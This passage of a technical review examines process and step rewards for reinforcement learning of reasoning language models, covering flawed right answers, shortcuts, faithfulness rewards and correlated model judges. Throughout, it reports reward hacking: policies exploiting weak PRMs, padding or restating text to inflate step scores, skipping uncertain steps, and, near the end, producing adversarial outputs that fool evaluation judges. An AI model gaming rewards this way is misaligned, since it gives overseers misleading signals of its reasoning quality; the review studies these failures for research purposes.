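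PROF also worked with a weak PRM. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, which Tiwari and colleagues' policy had heavily exploited, the two versions still reached 51.0% and 50.5% on the 7-billion model. A filter gives the policy less to exploit because a high process score can only get a rollout into the training batch, while the final answer still determines its reward. But the filter isn't very precise. When Ye and colleagues dropped the lower-scoring half of an untrained model's solutions with correct answers, they removed 66% of those that Claude had judged flawed, compared with the 50% expected from dropping half at random.

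PROF has nothing to offer when every answer is wrong, because the rollouts it keeps still have identical rewards.

### If the PRM misses D's false claim

D's third step is the false claim that nothing is counted twice, and its last step correctly adds 63 and 50. A PRM that misses the false claim may therefore find no error in D. Suppose it scores all four of D's steps 1 but still catches the error in C. For PROGRS, the earlier process scores of 0.4 for C and 0.8 for D still apply, because they already reflect a judge that missed the claim. The table shows the advantage of D's false third step and, for comparison, C's true third step. VPPO is shown without the shortened prefix, with a second row for the case where the PRM flags D's last step.

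| Method | D's false claim in the group A, B, C, D | D's false claim in the group C, C, D, D | C's true third step in the group C, C, D, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPPO, no error found in D | −0.59 | −0.19 | +0.31 |
| VPPO, last step of D flagged | −0.19 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| VeriGate | −1 | 0 | −0.82 |
| PROGRS | −0.90 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| PROF-BOTH, keeping half | D dropped | No signal | No signal |

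The scales differ between methods, so the signs and the order within a row matter more than the sizes. When some answers are right, no method rewards the false claim. VeriGate doesn't use the PRM in that case, and in VPPO and PROGRS the outcome term outweighs the PRM's mistake. PROF-BOTH doesn't penalize D, because it discards wrong answers with high process scores.

In the all-wrong group, VeriGate and PROGRS both favour D's false claim over C's true observation. VPPO does not, whether the PRM finds no error in D or flags the error one step late. In the first case, VPPO overrides the PRM because D's final answer is wrong, and gives D no reward. In the second, it rewards the false claim as much as the true one, unless the shortened prefix excludes the false claim. VPPO is therefore vulnerable to a PRM that finds the error too late, while VeriGate and PROGRS are also vulnerable to one that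 finds no error.

### Restarting from the sound steps

A trainer can also use a sound opening without rewarding it. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) prompt the policy to identify the first wrong step in one of its failed rollouts. They cut the rollout just before that step, sample four new continuations and check the final answers. The update compares the four continuations with one another and excludes the shared opening. They make no further use of the failed rollout itself in training. They also apply standard GRPO to four ordinary rollouts of the same problem.

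If the failed rollout is C, the policy gets four more attempts at the last subtraction, and training reinforces those that reach 98 over those that don't. If the policy misses D's false claim and cuts the rollout after it, most continuations will fail and training will gain little from them. This wastes computation, but the false claim earns no reward. A continuation that reaches 98 through a second error that cancels the first would still earn full credit, as it would under any answer check.

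Locating the error is the weak point. Samanta and colleagues compared where the policy cut failed attempts at programming problems with where Claude Opus 4.5 judged the error to be, and about half of the cuts came too late. At least one of the four continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time when the opening was free of the error, compared with 16.3% when it contained the error. Restarting from a random step did about as well as GRPO overall, so the choice of step seems to matter.

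The results are mixed. On programming problems, the method reached the same pass rates as GRPO two to three times as fast. After training on olympiad mathematics, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 25.5% with the method and 25.0% with GRPO on problems from the same source, compared with 26.0% before training. The method's largest gain over GRPO was on physics questions, where it scored 45.5% compared with 26.9%, but random restarts reached 39.8% and scores varied by about 12 points between runs.

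Other methods use failures differently. *Learning from Failures* (2026) describes turning failed rollouts into correction exercises for the policy. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) starts the policy partway through a reference solution and controls the difficulty by adjusting the length of the supplied part. The supplied part doesn't depend on a PRM or on the policy's own judgment, but the method requires an existing worked solution to the problem.

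## How often do right answers rest on wrong steps, and do step rewards reduce it?

Most of the gains described so far are in final answers. Tan and colleagues' method, for example, beat outcome-only training in 28 of 30 comparisons, all of which counted right answers or working programs. Rollouts A and B would count equally in such a comparison, although B reaches 98 through two errors that cancel out. It leaves 15 out of the multiples of 5, then misses that 15 belongs in both lists. B is a flawed positive, a solution with a right answer and at least one wrong step. Someone has to read the solutions to find out how common flawed positives are, and the result depends on the reader as well as the model.

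### The first comparison on reasoning errors

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model in several ways on GSM8K. For each version, two raters looked for wrong steps in its solutions to 200 problems it had answered correctly. For reinforcement learning, they sampled many solutions, selected good ones and trained the model to imitate them. At test time, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, then chose one by majority vote or with a reward model.

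| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Flawed share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
| Imitation, then final answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6%) |
| Final answers only | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) |
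| Scores from an outcome-trained reward model | The same kind of reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4%) |
| Imitation, then scores from an outcome-trained reward model | The same kind of reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8%) |
| Imitation, then scores from a human-labelled PRM | The same PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1%) |

The low end of each range counts only solutions that both raters marked as flawed, and the high end counts solutions that at least one rater marked as flawed. The ranges are wide because raters often disagree about whether the reasoning that led to a right answer is flawed.

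The first two rows do not establish that outcome rewards produce worse reasoning, though they are the usual evidence for it. The outcome-only model started from a prompt with five worked examples, and Uesato and colleagues did not measure its flawed share before training, so the flaws may have been there from the start. The third row is a cleaner test, in which final-answer training was added to a model that had already imitated human solutions. The flawed share went from 11.4% to 12.1%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Outcome training did not remove the flaws, but there is no clear sign that it caused them.

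The lowest share of right answers resting on wrong steps came from using a reward model trained without step labels. The model was trained only to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer, yet its step scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

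### Counts on harder problems

That warning matters because flawed positives are much more common on hard problems. In ProcessBench, they made up about half of the right answers to Omni-MATH problems but very few of those to GSM8K problems. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-32B to judge three models' solutions to DAPO-Math problems and found flaws in 20% to 40% of those with right answers.

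Model judges make such counts affordable, but they can miss flawed solutions or flag sound ones. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, compared Gemini-2.5-Pro with human annotators on 859 solutions with right answers. Gemini flagged 388 as flawed, and the annotators disagreed about 93 of those. It missed only 9 of the 304 that the annotators considered flawed. The paper reports a precision of 98% and describes spurious accusations as very rare, but the 98% is the share of solutions Gemini approved that the annotators also approved. About a quarter of the solutions it flagged were sound according to the annotators, so its estimate of the flawed share was 45%, compared with their 35%.

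Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, instead count solutions that replace the reasoning a problem is meant to test with a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or searching numerically. In one of their examples, a model must find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimates their size, tests nearby numbers and multiplies candidates until the product matches. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut, although the matching product proves the answer, since a number has only one prime factorisation. B tries the expected method but gets it wrong, so their count might well not include it.

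Ren and colleagues had a panel of model judges check 3,528 solutions to hard science and mathematics problems from eleven models. The panel found shortcuts behind 8.2% of Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview's right answers, 21.0% of GPT-5.5's and 44.1% of GPT-4.1's. On a separate sample, it agreed with subject experts 75% of the time, missing 39% of the shortcuts the experts had identified and wrongly flagging 17% of the clean solutions. With those error rates, the panel would overcount shortcuts whenever the true share was below about 30%, because false flags would outnumber missed shortcuts. Ren and colleagues' conclusion that their rates are lower bounds therefore doesn't follow for the lower rates.

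Successive GPT and Gemini models used fewer shortcuts. So did successive Claude Opus models until version 4.8, which used more than 4.7. Prompting can also reduce shortcuts. The strictest instructions cut the share of solutions with shortcuts from 22.3% to 6.9%, but accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, mostly because the models declined to answer. The share of answers that were both right and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%.

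### The case that outcome rewards favour sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that checking answers is enough to improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that a sound solution has the right answer, β the same chance for an unsound one, and p the share of the policy's solutions that are sound. With large groups, the average GRPO advantages are

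sound: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

unsound: −p(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, training pushes sound solutions up and unsound ones down, and Wen and colleagues conclude that sound reasoning becomes steadily more common.

The theorem's premise is easy to satisfy because the paper defines sound reasoning as accurate and complete, and such reasoning nearly always ends in the right answer. Only A is sound among our four rollouts, so α is 1 and β is ⅓, and the premise holds. The unsound rollouts have an average advantage of −⅓, as the theorem predicts, but B, which is unsound, has an advantage of +1.

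The theorem describes unsound solutions on average, but the policy learns particular habits. A habit that reaches the right answer with probability b has an average advantage of (b − μ)/σ, where μ is the policy's overall accuracy. Training therefore reinforces any shortcut that reaches the right answer more often than the policy's average attempt. The table shows a hypothetical policy with an accuracy of 42%.

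| Kind of solution | Share of attempts | Chance of a right answer | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20% | 100% | +1.18 |
| Unsound, using a good shortcut | 20% | 80% | +0.77 |
| Unsound in other ways | 60% | 10% | −0.65 |

Unsound solutions succeed only 27.5% of the time overall, so the premise holds, but the shortcut still becomes more common. Suppose training removes the third kind of solution and leaves equal numbers of the other two. Accuracy rises to 90%, and sound solutions go from 20% to 50% of attempts, but the flawed share of right answers falls only from 52% to 44%. From then on, the shortcut has a negative advantage and should slowly decline, unless it always gives the right answer. B's pair of mistakes always gives 98, so the outcome reward never penalizes it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training may reinforce incorrect reasoning that happens to produce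 right answers.

Shortcuts can therefore be a concern even if α is not smaller than β, as long as some unsound habits succeed often enough. Whether real models have such habits is an empirical question.

### What CoT-Pass@K shows

Researchers often report Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. On this measure, an untrained base model often catches up with its trained version when K is large, which has led some to suspect that reinforcement learning adds no new ability. Wen and colleagues propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. If D of G sampled solutions pass both tests, then

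CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K)/C(G, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. For our four rollouts, Pass@2 is 83% and CoT-Pass@2 is 50%.

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on outcome rewards. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model checked each solution several times. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up on Pass@K, which requires at least one correct final answer in K attempts. It stayed behind at every K up to 1,024 on CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the reasoning behind that answer to be correct. The models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

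A judge's mistakes matter more when K is large. If a judge wrongly approves 3% of flawed solutions and a model produces 100 flawed solutions with the right answer, the judge has a 95% chance of approving at least one. This error would mostly help the base model, so it can't explain the gap. However, a judge that marks down terse solutions for missing steps could widen the gap, since a base model may skip steps it could have justified.

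Wen and colleagues also repeated the training themselves. The share of right answers with sound reasoning rose slowly from the start. After 180 training steps, the policy answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but the judge still found flaws in a substantial fraction of those solutions. When Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on outcome rewards, the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30% as accuracy rose. The two runs used different models and judges, so we can't tell from them whether this share usually falls. In both runs, some right answers still had flawed reasoning after outcome-only training.

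### Giving flawed right answers less reward

Ding and colleagues want training to use flawed positives early and discourage them later. Their method, FAPO, gives a reward of 1 for a sound solution with the right answer, 0 for a flawed solution with the right answer, and −1 for a wrong answer. After GRPO subtracts the group mean, these rewards are the same as a correctness gate with a process score of 1 for sound solutions and 0 for flawed ones.

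The gate still gives B a positive advantage when the policy is weak. The rewards for A, B, C and D are 1, 0, −1 and −1, so B's advantage is +0.30. If a second copy of A replaced D, B's advantage would be −0.30. A flawed positive gets a negative advantage once the sound solutions in its group outnumber the wrong answers.

Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter detector to find the flaws, using labels from Qwen3-32B. The detector earned 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. When it correctly called a solution flawed, it lost up to one point for naming a step far from the real error. This penalty discourages guessing "flawed" without finding the flaw. The detector scored 83.3 on ProcessBench, but its prompt includes the correct answer, which the PRMs described earlier did not have.

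They trained Qwen2.5-32B with and without the penalty for flawed positives.

| Measure | Outcome reward | FAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on six benchmarks | 51.0% | 54.8% |
| Flawed share of right answers, AIME 2024 | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| Flawed share of right answers, AIME 2025 | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| Flawed share of right answers, GPQA-Diamond | 45.7% | 42.0% |
| Flawed solutions found by people in all three | 15 of 60 | 9 of 60 |

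Accuracy and measured soundness both improved, which few other experiments with step or process rewards have shown. Qwen3-32B was the judge for the middle three rows and had also labelled the detector's training data, so the policy may partly have learned to avoid the flaws that Qwen3-32B detects. The human check also showed an improvement, but its sample was too small to rule out chance. Flaws remained common on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test on which a model can guess.

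Ding and colleagues also tried a more detailed step reward, based on the share of correct steps before the first error. Accuracy improved at first and then stalled. Under this reward, the policy had learned to write only the steps it was confident about and skip the rest, which made its reasoning less complete.

### Rubrics against miracle steps

Mang and colleagues call a jump to a correct result that nothing before it supports a "miracle step". One model worked through an incorrect equation to x = −827, then wrote the correct x = 73 on the next line. To find out where such answers come from, they made a 4-billion-parameter model answer without reasoning. The right answer was among its 64 most likely responses for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems where a right answer followed other kinds of flawed reasoning. This suggests that the model has often memorized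 the answer, though the evidence is only correlational.

Mang and colleagues' remedy replaces the outcome reward with a score from 0 to 10. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, requiring, for example, that a solution justify each step and check that it isn't dividing by zero. It then marked sample solutions, and a 4-billion-parameter reward model learned to reproduce the marks. About 18% of solutions with the top mark still had flaws. The team trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on these scores and another, with the same settings, on final answers.

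| Measure | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 problems solved within 1,024 attempts | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| The same, counting only solutions Gemini calls sound | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Flawed share of right answers on four benchmarks, according to Gemini | 46% | 45% |
| Flawed share of right answers on four benchmarks, according to people | 38% (152 of 403) | 33% (153 of 457) |

The impressive results in the first two rows measure how often a sound solution turns up among many attempts. For a typical right answer, the human count shows a much smaller difference, which could be due to sampling error. The count is still encouraging because the rubric-trained policy produced 304 sound solutions in this sample, compared with 251, while the number of flawed ones barely changed. That policy also solved more problems, and the additional ones were probably harder, which would tend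 to raise its share of flawed solutions.

Mang and colleagues report that miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. That count leaves out solutions that Gemini gave full marks, so it excludes the flaws that a policy trained on such marks would be most likely to keep. Flaws that did not affect the final answer rose from 67 to 118. This category includes solutions like B, because the judge's instructions assign it pairs of errors that cancel each other out. Mang and colleagues attribute the rise to longer solutions, which give the policy more chances to make small mistakes.

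### Grading proofs when there is no answer to check

A proof has no final answer for a program to check against a key, so the outcome to be graded is the quality of the reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a grader that lists a proof's faults and then scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, or 0 if it has a fatal flaw. The grader's reward was initially 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and an expert's, provided it used the required format.

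This reward allowed the grader to produce flawed positives of its own. If an expert had given B's argument 0 for omitting 15, the grader could earn full reward by also giving it 0 but citing the multiples of 3, which are correct, as the fault. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model on expert ratings of the grader's reports to check whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score. The trainer multiplies the grader's reward by the result, so the grader can now lose its whole reward for inventing a fault, even when its score is right. The average quality of its reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss in scoring accuracy, though the second model supplied those quality ratings.

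The policy that writes the proofs must also assess its own work. Its reward is 0.76 times the grader's score plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. The self-assessment score depends on how closely the policy's rating of its own work matches the grader's and on whether the faults it names are real.

| Grader's score | Policy's own score | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
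| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A policy that cannot prove a result does better to report the failure than to present a bad proof as complete. Before this training, the policy tended to label its proofs correct even when the grader easily found faults in them.

Human experts marked the final model's contest proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The experts' marks are much stronger evidence of sound reasoning than a score from the model's own grader. But the contest results depended on a large search, which began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 grading reports on each proof, so they don't show how much the second check contributed.

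*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses the same idea. It trains a 35-billion-parameter verifier with GRPO, using a second model to reward explanations that match the faults experts found. The verifier accepts a proof only if all eight passes accept it. Suppose each pass has a 30% chance of noticing a subtle flaw and the passes are independent. Eight passes would catch the flaw 94% of the time. But if each pass also had a 5% chance of inventing a fault, eight passes would reject 34% of sound proofs. 64 passes would reject 47% of sound proofs if each had even a 1% chance of inventing a fault. Requiring unanimous approval is therefore practical only if the verifier rarely invents faults, and the second model's rewards train it not to.

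## Do step rewards keep reasoning tied to the evidence it was given?

When a model answers a question about supplied documents, a judge can compare each reasoning step with the documents, so a trainer can score steps for faithfulness without human step labels. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes an early method of this kind, FSPO, in which a language model decides whether the evidence entails each sentence, and the trainer adds these scores to the reward for the final answer. In 2026, two research teams developed the idea further, and each called its method FaithRL.

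### Crediting only the steps that the evidence supports

*FaithRL: Learning to Reason Faithfully through Step-Level Faithfulness Maximization* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models on questions that need two to four facts from different documents. Some questions lack a necessary document, and the right response to those is "I don't know". The dataset breaks each question into simpler ones with known answers, and a language model turned these questions and answers into a list of evidence statements. For a question asking when the writer of "Crazy Little Thing Called Love" died, the two statements are that Freddie Mercury wrote the song and that he died in 1991.

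The objective is to maximise the probability that a rollout uses all the facts on the list and no others. Gui and colleagues argue that this avoids teaching the model either to always guess or to always refuse. Guessing always beats refusing if training rewards only right answers, because a guess might be right, while refusing every question is safest if training only penalises wrong answers. Their argument assumes that a model which uses all the evidence will answer correctly. According to their judge, this held 73% of the time before training and 91% after.

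The training method approximates the objective in two parts. The first is an outcome reward of +y for a right response, 0 for refusing an answerable question and −x for a wrong answer, where x and y are the model's rates of right and wrong responses before training. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, x is about 0.59 and y about 0.16, so refusing earns more on average unless the chance of being right exceeds 78%. (GRPO's normalisation means that the exact amounts matter only in groups containing all three outcomes.)

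The second part adjusts the advantage of each step. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct checks every sentence against the evidence list. The trainer then sets the advantage to zero for unsupported steps in rollouts with a positive advantage and for supported steps in rollouts with a negative one, the same rule as *ScalePRM*'s selective advantage.

With step rewards, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training. Under GRPO with outcome rewards, the share did not rise meaningfully. Part of the increase may come from the model leaving out steps that only state a plan or repeat something, because the judge is instructed to count those as unsupported too.

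The team then tested the trained models on GSM8K, using the reference solutions as evidence. They report that faithfulness within correct answers was 68.3% for FaithRL and 52.3% for GRPO. However, these figures divide the supported steps in correct answers by the steps in *all* answers, so they also rise when a model gets more problems right, and FaithRL's accuracy was 86.9% against GRPO's 72.3%. Dividing by only the steps in correct answers gives 79.5% and 72.7%, a gap of 7 points instead of 16. FaithRL's correct answers had an average of 0.7 unsupported steps, down from 1.2 with GRPO, and slightly fewer supported ones. Some steps counted as unsupported may be valid steps of a method that the reference solution did not use.

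On the document questions, the model became more cautious. The table averages three datasets.

| Model | Training | Right, answerable questions | Wrong, answerable questions | Right, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GRPO | 80.2% | 13.3% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | FaithRL | 77.0% | 11.3% | 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 78.2% | 16.2% | 87.5% |
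| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | FaithRL | 70.7% | 8.7% | 94.1% |

Half of the test questions are unanswerable, so Qwen's overall accuracy hardly changed (82.4%, against 82.8% with GRPO). But on the dataset used for training, it refused 37% of the answerable questions, compared with 11% under GRPO. Most of the caution comes from the outcome reward. Across all questions, that reward alone cut Qwen's wrong answers from 14.4% to 8.8%. Adding the step rule brought a modest but useful gain, cutting wrong answers to 7.3% and raising right responses from 79.8% to 82.4%.

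### Scoring each sentence with a hallucination detector

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied three reasoning models of 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. Before training, 67% of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's answers to questions about news articles were supported by the passage, but only 6% of its reasoning traces were free of unsupported sentences. Training with GRPO made the answers more faithful to the passage but made the reasoning less faithful.

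FaithRL uses HHEM-2.1, a hallucination detector, to check each sentence of the reasoning against the passage. If the final answer is right, a supported sentence gets +1 and an unsupported one gets −1. If the answer is wrong, every sentence gets −1, which makes this a form of correctness gate. The trainer then subtracts the group's average reward per token.

The trainer also cuts a rollout just before its first unsupported sentence and has the policy continue from there. Samanta and colleagues restarted failed rollouts in a similar way, but this trainer keeps both the original and the new version in the training group. If the original earns R and the new version earns R′, the old ending gets R, the new ending gets R′, and their shared opening gets the average, (R + R′)/2. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the new version earned a higher reward 83% of the time.

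Three invented rollouts for the Freddie Mercury question show how the two methods differ. E and F give the right answer, and G gives a wrong one. The table leaves out resampling and the tokens of the final answer, and gives every step the same length.

| Step | Supported? | GRPO | Gui and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1: Mercury wrote the song | Yes | +0.71 | +0.71 | +1 |
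| E2: He died in 1991 | Yes | +0.71 | +0.71 | +1 |
| F1: Elvis Presley wrote the song | No | +0.71 | 0 | −1 |
| F2: The song's writer died in 1991 | Yes | +0.71 | +0.71 | +1 |
| G1: Mercury wrote the song | Yes | −1.41 | 0 | −1 |
| G2: He died in 1992 | No | −1.41 | −1.41 | −1 |

F1 is a wrong step in an attempt that reached the right answer. The first method gives it no credit, while the second penalises it. The second method is also harsher on G1, a sound step in a failed attempt, but resampling makes up for this. If the policy continues from G1 and reaches the correct answer, 1991, G1 appears once with −1 and once with +1, and the two roughly cancel.

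The next table averages five question-answering datasets. The answer score is an F1 that measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| Model | Answer score: untrained, GRPO, FaithRL | Answers the passage supports: untrained, GRPO, FaithRL |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9, 38.7, 62.3 | 66.2%, 77.3%, 79.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 60.2, 63.7, 65.1 | 81.3%, 80.0%, 83.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.3, 69.9, 73.7 | 90.1%, 81.8%, 91.5% |

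On the news questions that the DeepSeek model answered correctly, the share of unsupported sentences in its reasoning also fell, from 21.0% before training to 7.5% after. For Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 8.3% to 5.4%.

The GRPO baseline looks weak, since it lowered the DeepSeek model's answer score even though it rewarded only right answers. During training, GRPO's rollouts averaged about 1,030 tokens for the DeepSeek model and 1,500 to 1,800 for the two Qwen models, with a limit of 2,048. FaithRL's rollouts averaged 200 to 340 tokens. Some GRPO rollouts may have reached the limit before giving an answer, so part of FaithRL's lead could come from its shorter rollouts.

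The sentence rewards alone also did little to make the answers more faithful. Without resampling, the passage supported 67.2% of the DeepSeek model's answers, about the same as before training and well below GRPO's 77.3%. The contrast between two continuations of the same opening seems to have mattered more than the +1 and −1 rewards.

Nie and colleagues also tested whether unsupported sentences behind right answers do any harm. GPT-5.2 wrote new questions designed to trigger the same misreadings, and the untrained DeepSeek model gave unfaithful answers to 59% of them. This suggests the unsupported sentences often reflected a real misunderstanding of the passage. But the researchers kept the hardest of five candidate questions each time and had no comparison set based on supported sentences, so the 59% probably overstates the harm.

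### True sentences that add nothing

Rewarding supported sentences gives the model an incentive to restate the passage. Suppose a sentence receives 1 if the detector marks it as supported and −1 if it doesn't, and the detector marks a new inference as supported 80% of the time. The inference then receives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, while a sentence copied from the passage receives almost 1.

The DeepSeek model learned to do this. One question was whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born earlier. The model wrote hundreds of words, repeating who had directed each film and adding that this "aligns with" the provided information. It mentioned both birth dates once but never compared them.

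Nie and colleagues responded with an information-gain penalty. For each sentence, an embedding model finds the most similar earlier sentence, called the anchor. If the similarity exceeds 0.9 and the detector approved the sentence, the trainer reduces the sentence's reward by 0.2 times the number of sentences that have matched that anchor so far. The first repeat receives 0.8, the second receives 0.6, and the fifth and all later repeats receive nothing. A separate penalty covers repeated strings of words.

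The information-gain penalty does not fully discourage repetition or irrelevant copying. The first repeat still earns more than the risky inference in the example above. If each repeat most resembles the one just before it, the anchor keeps changing and the penalty never exceeds 0.2. A policy could also avoid the penalty by copying a different irrelevant fact from the passage each time, because the penalty compares sentences only with the model's own earlier reasoning. The penalty's measured benefit was small. Removing it lowered the DeepSeek model's answer score from 62.3 to 61.1 and the share of supported answers from 79.8% to 77.9%.

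Gui and colleagues' judge can better catch irrelevant facts because it accepts only steps that match the short list of necessary evidence. However, someone must first annotate each question with the facts needed to answer it.

Another option is to reward relevance directly. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that a reward for factual accuracy alone led a model to include true but less relevant facts. A judge preferred this model's responses to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a relevance reward raised this to 54.4%, while factual precision stayed 23 points above the original model's.

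### Answer rewards with and without step support

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) introduces a benchmark of step labels for reasoning over supplied text. The labels show whether each step is faithful to the text, not whether it reports the model's real computation. Annotators labelled 437 reasoning traces from ten models. Of the traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. The researchers had picked traces on which model judges disagreed, so this rate may not be typical.

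They also ran the most direct comparison of training with and without a step reward. One version of GRPO rewarded only word overlap between the model's answer and the correct answer. The other also rewarded the share of steps that a 4-billion-parameter PRM marked as faithful.

| Qwen3 model | Training | Answer score, logic questions | Answer score, document questions | Faithful steps, Qwen judge | Faithful steps, Gemma judge |
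|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | None | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7% | 68.2% |
| 1.7B | Answer only | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| 1.7B | Answer and steps | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6% | 74.1% |
| 4B | None | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3% | 74.3% |
| 4B | Answer only | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7% | 75.6% |
| 4B | Answer and steps | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7% | 76.2% |
| 8B | None | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3% | 78.4% |
| 8B | Answer only | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1% | 77.5% |
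| 8B | Answer and steps | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1% | 79.8% |

Rewarding only answers made the reasoning less faithful in the smallest and largest models. Adding the step reward improved both faithfulness and answers at every size, but only the smallest model's gain in faithfulness is large. The 4B model's gain over answer-only training is 1 point or less, and Pham and colleagues don't report how much results vary between runs.

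The reward doesn't depend on whether the final answer is correct, and because it averages over steps, a model can raise it by padding its reasoning with extra steps. We see no sign that the reward hurt answer scores, but without step counts for the trained models, we can't rule out that padding raised the faithfulness scores.

### When similar judges supply the reward and measure the result

All three studies used language models to measure faithfulness, and those models overlap to different degrees with the ones that supplied the reward.

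| Study | Model that scored steps in training | Model that measured the result | What people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gui and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | The same model | Nothing reported |
| Nie and colleagues | HHEM-2.1 | Qwen3-32B | HHEM-2.1, on 200 responses |
| Pham and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, trained on labels from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 judges | Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B | Both measuring judges, on the benchmark's 437 traces |

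In Nie and colleagues' check, 86% of the cases the detector flagged were real, and it caught 83% of the real cases. In the third study, the judges used for measurement had step F1 scores of 75 and 77 against the human labels. No study reports having people read the trained models' reasoning, where exploits of the reward would show up.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 steps are unsupported, and that the judge used in training and the judge used to measure faithfulness can both detect all 20. Suppose training then replaces these errors with 20 others that the training judge misses. If the measuring judge misses half of the new errors, measured faithfulness rises from 80% to 90%, although just as many steps are unsupported.

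Judges do share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on a closely related task, deciding whether one text supports another. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ = 0.39, nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent votes and two judges about 1.4. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges. Even so, ignoring shared errors made a difference between two systems look significant when it wasn't in up to 28% of their comparisons. The agreement between the Qwen and Gemma judges in *GRACE* is therefore weaker confirmation than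 it seems, especially since judges from the same two families labelled the PRM's training data.

Nie and colleagues' results are the least exposed to this problem, and one of their experiments partly tests for it. They replaced HHEM-2.1 with Qwen3-8B, which belongs to the same family as the measuring judge. If belonging to the same family had greatly inflated the scores, this version should have scored higher, but it scored lower for all three models. For Qwen3-1.7B, 83.4% of answers were judged faithful instead of 91.5%. HHEM-2.1 may simply be the better detector, which could hide a smaller bias. Their policies also come from the Qwen family, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, particularly related ones. That could raise every score in their tables, but it shouldn't much affect comparisons between training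 methods applied to the same model.

Other work shows that changing the judge can make a measured gain smaller or larger. In *Autorubric* (2026), a policy gained 0.039 according to the judge that had supplied its reward and 0.023 according to another, although the second judge graded newly sampled responses. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) optimised an agent's prompts rather than its weights, and reports a gain of 0.069 under judges from the original family and 0.129 under an outside one.

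A separate judge is not always enough. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes policies that learned to write adversarial outputs. These outputs earned high scores from the stronger judge used for evaluation and did well on a common benchmark.

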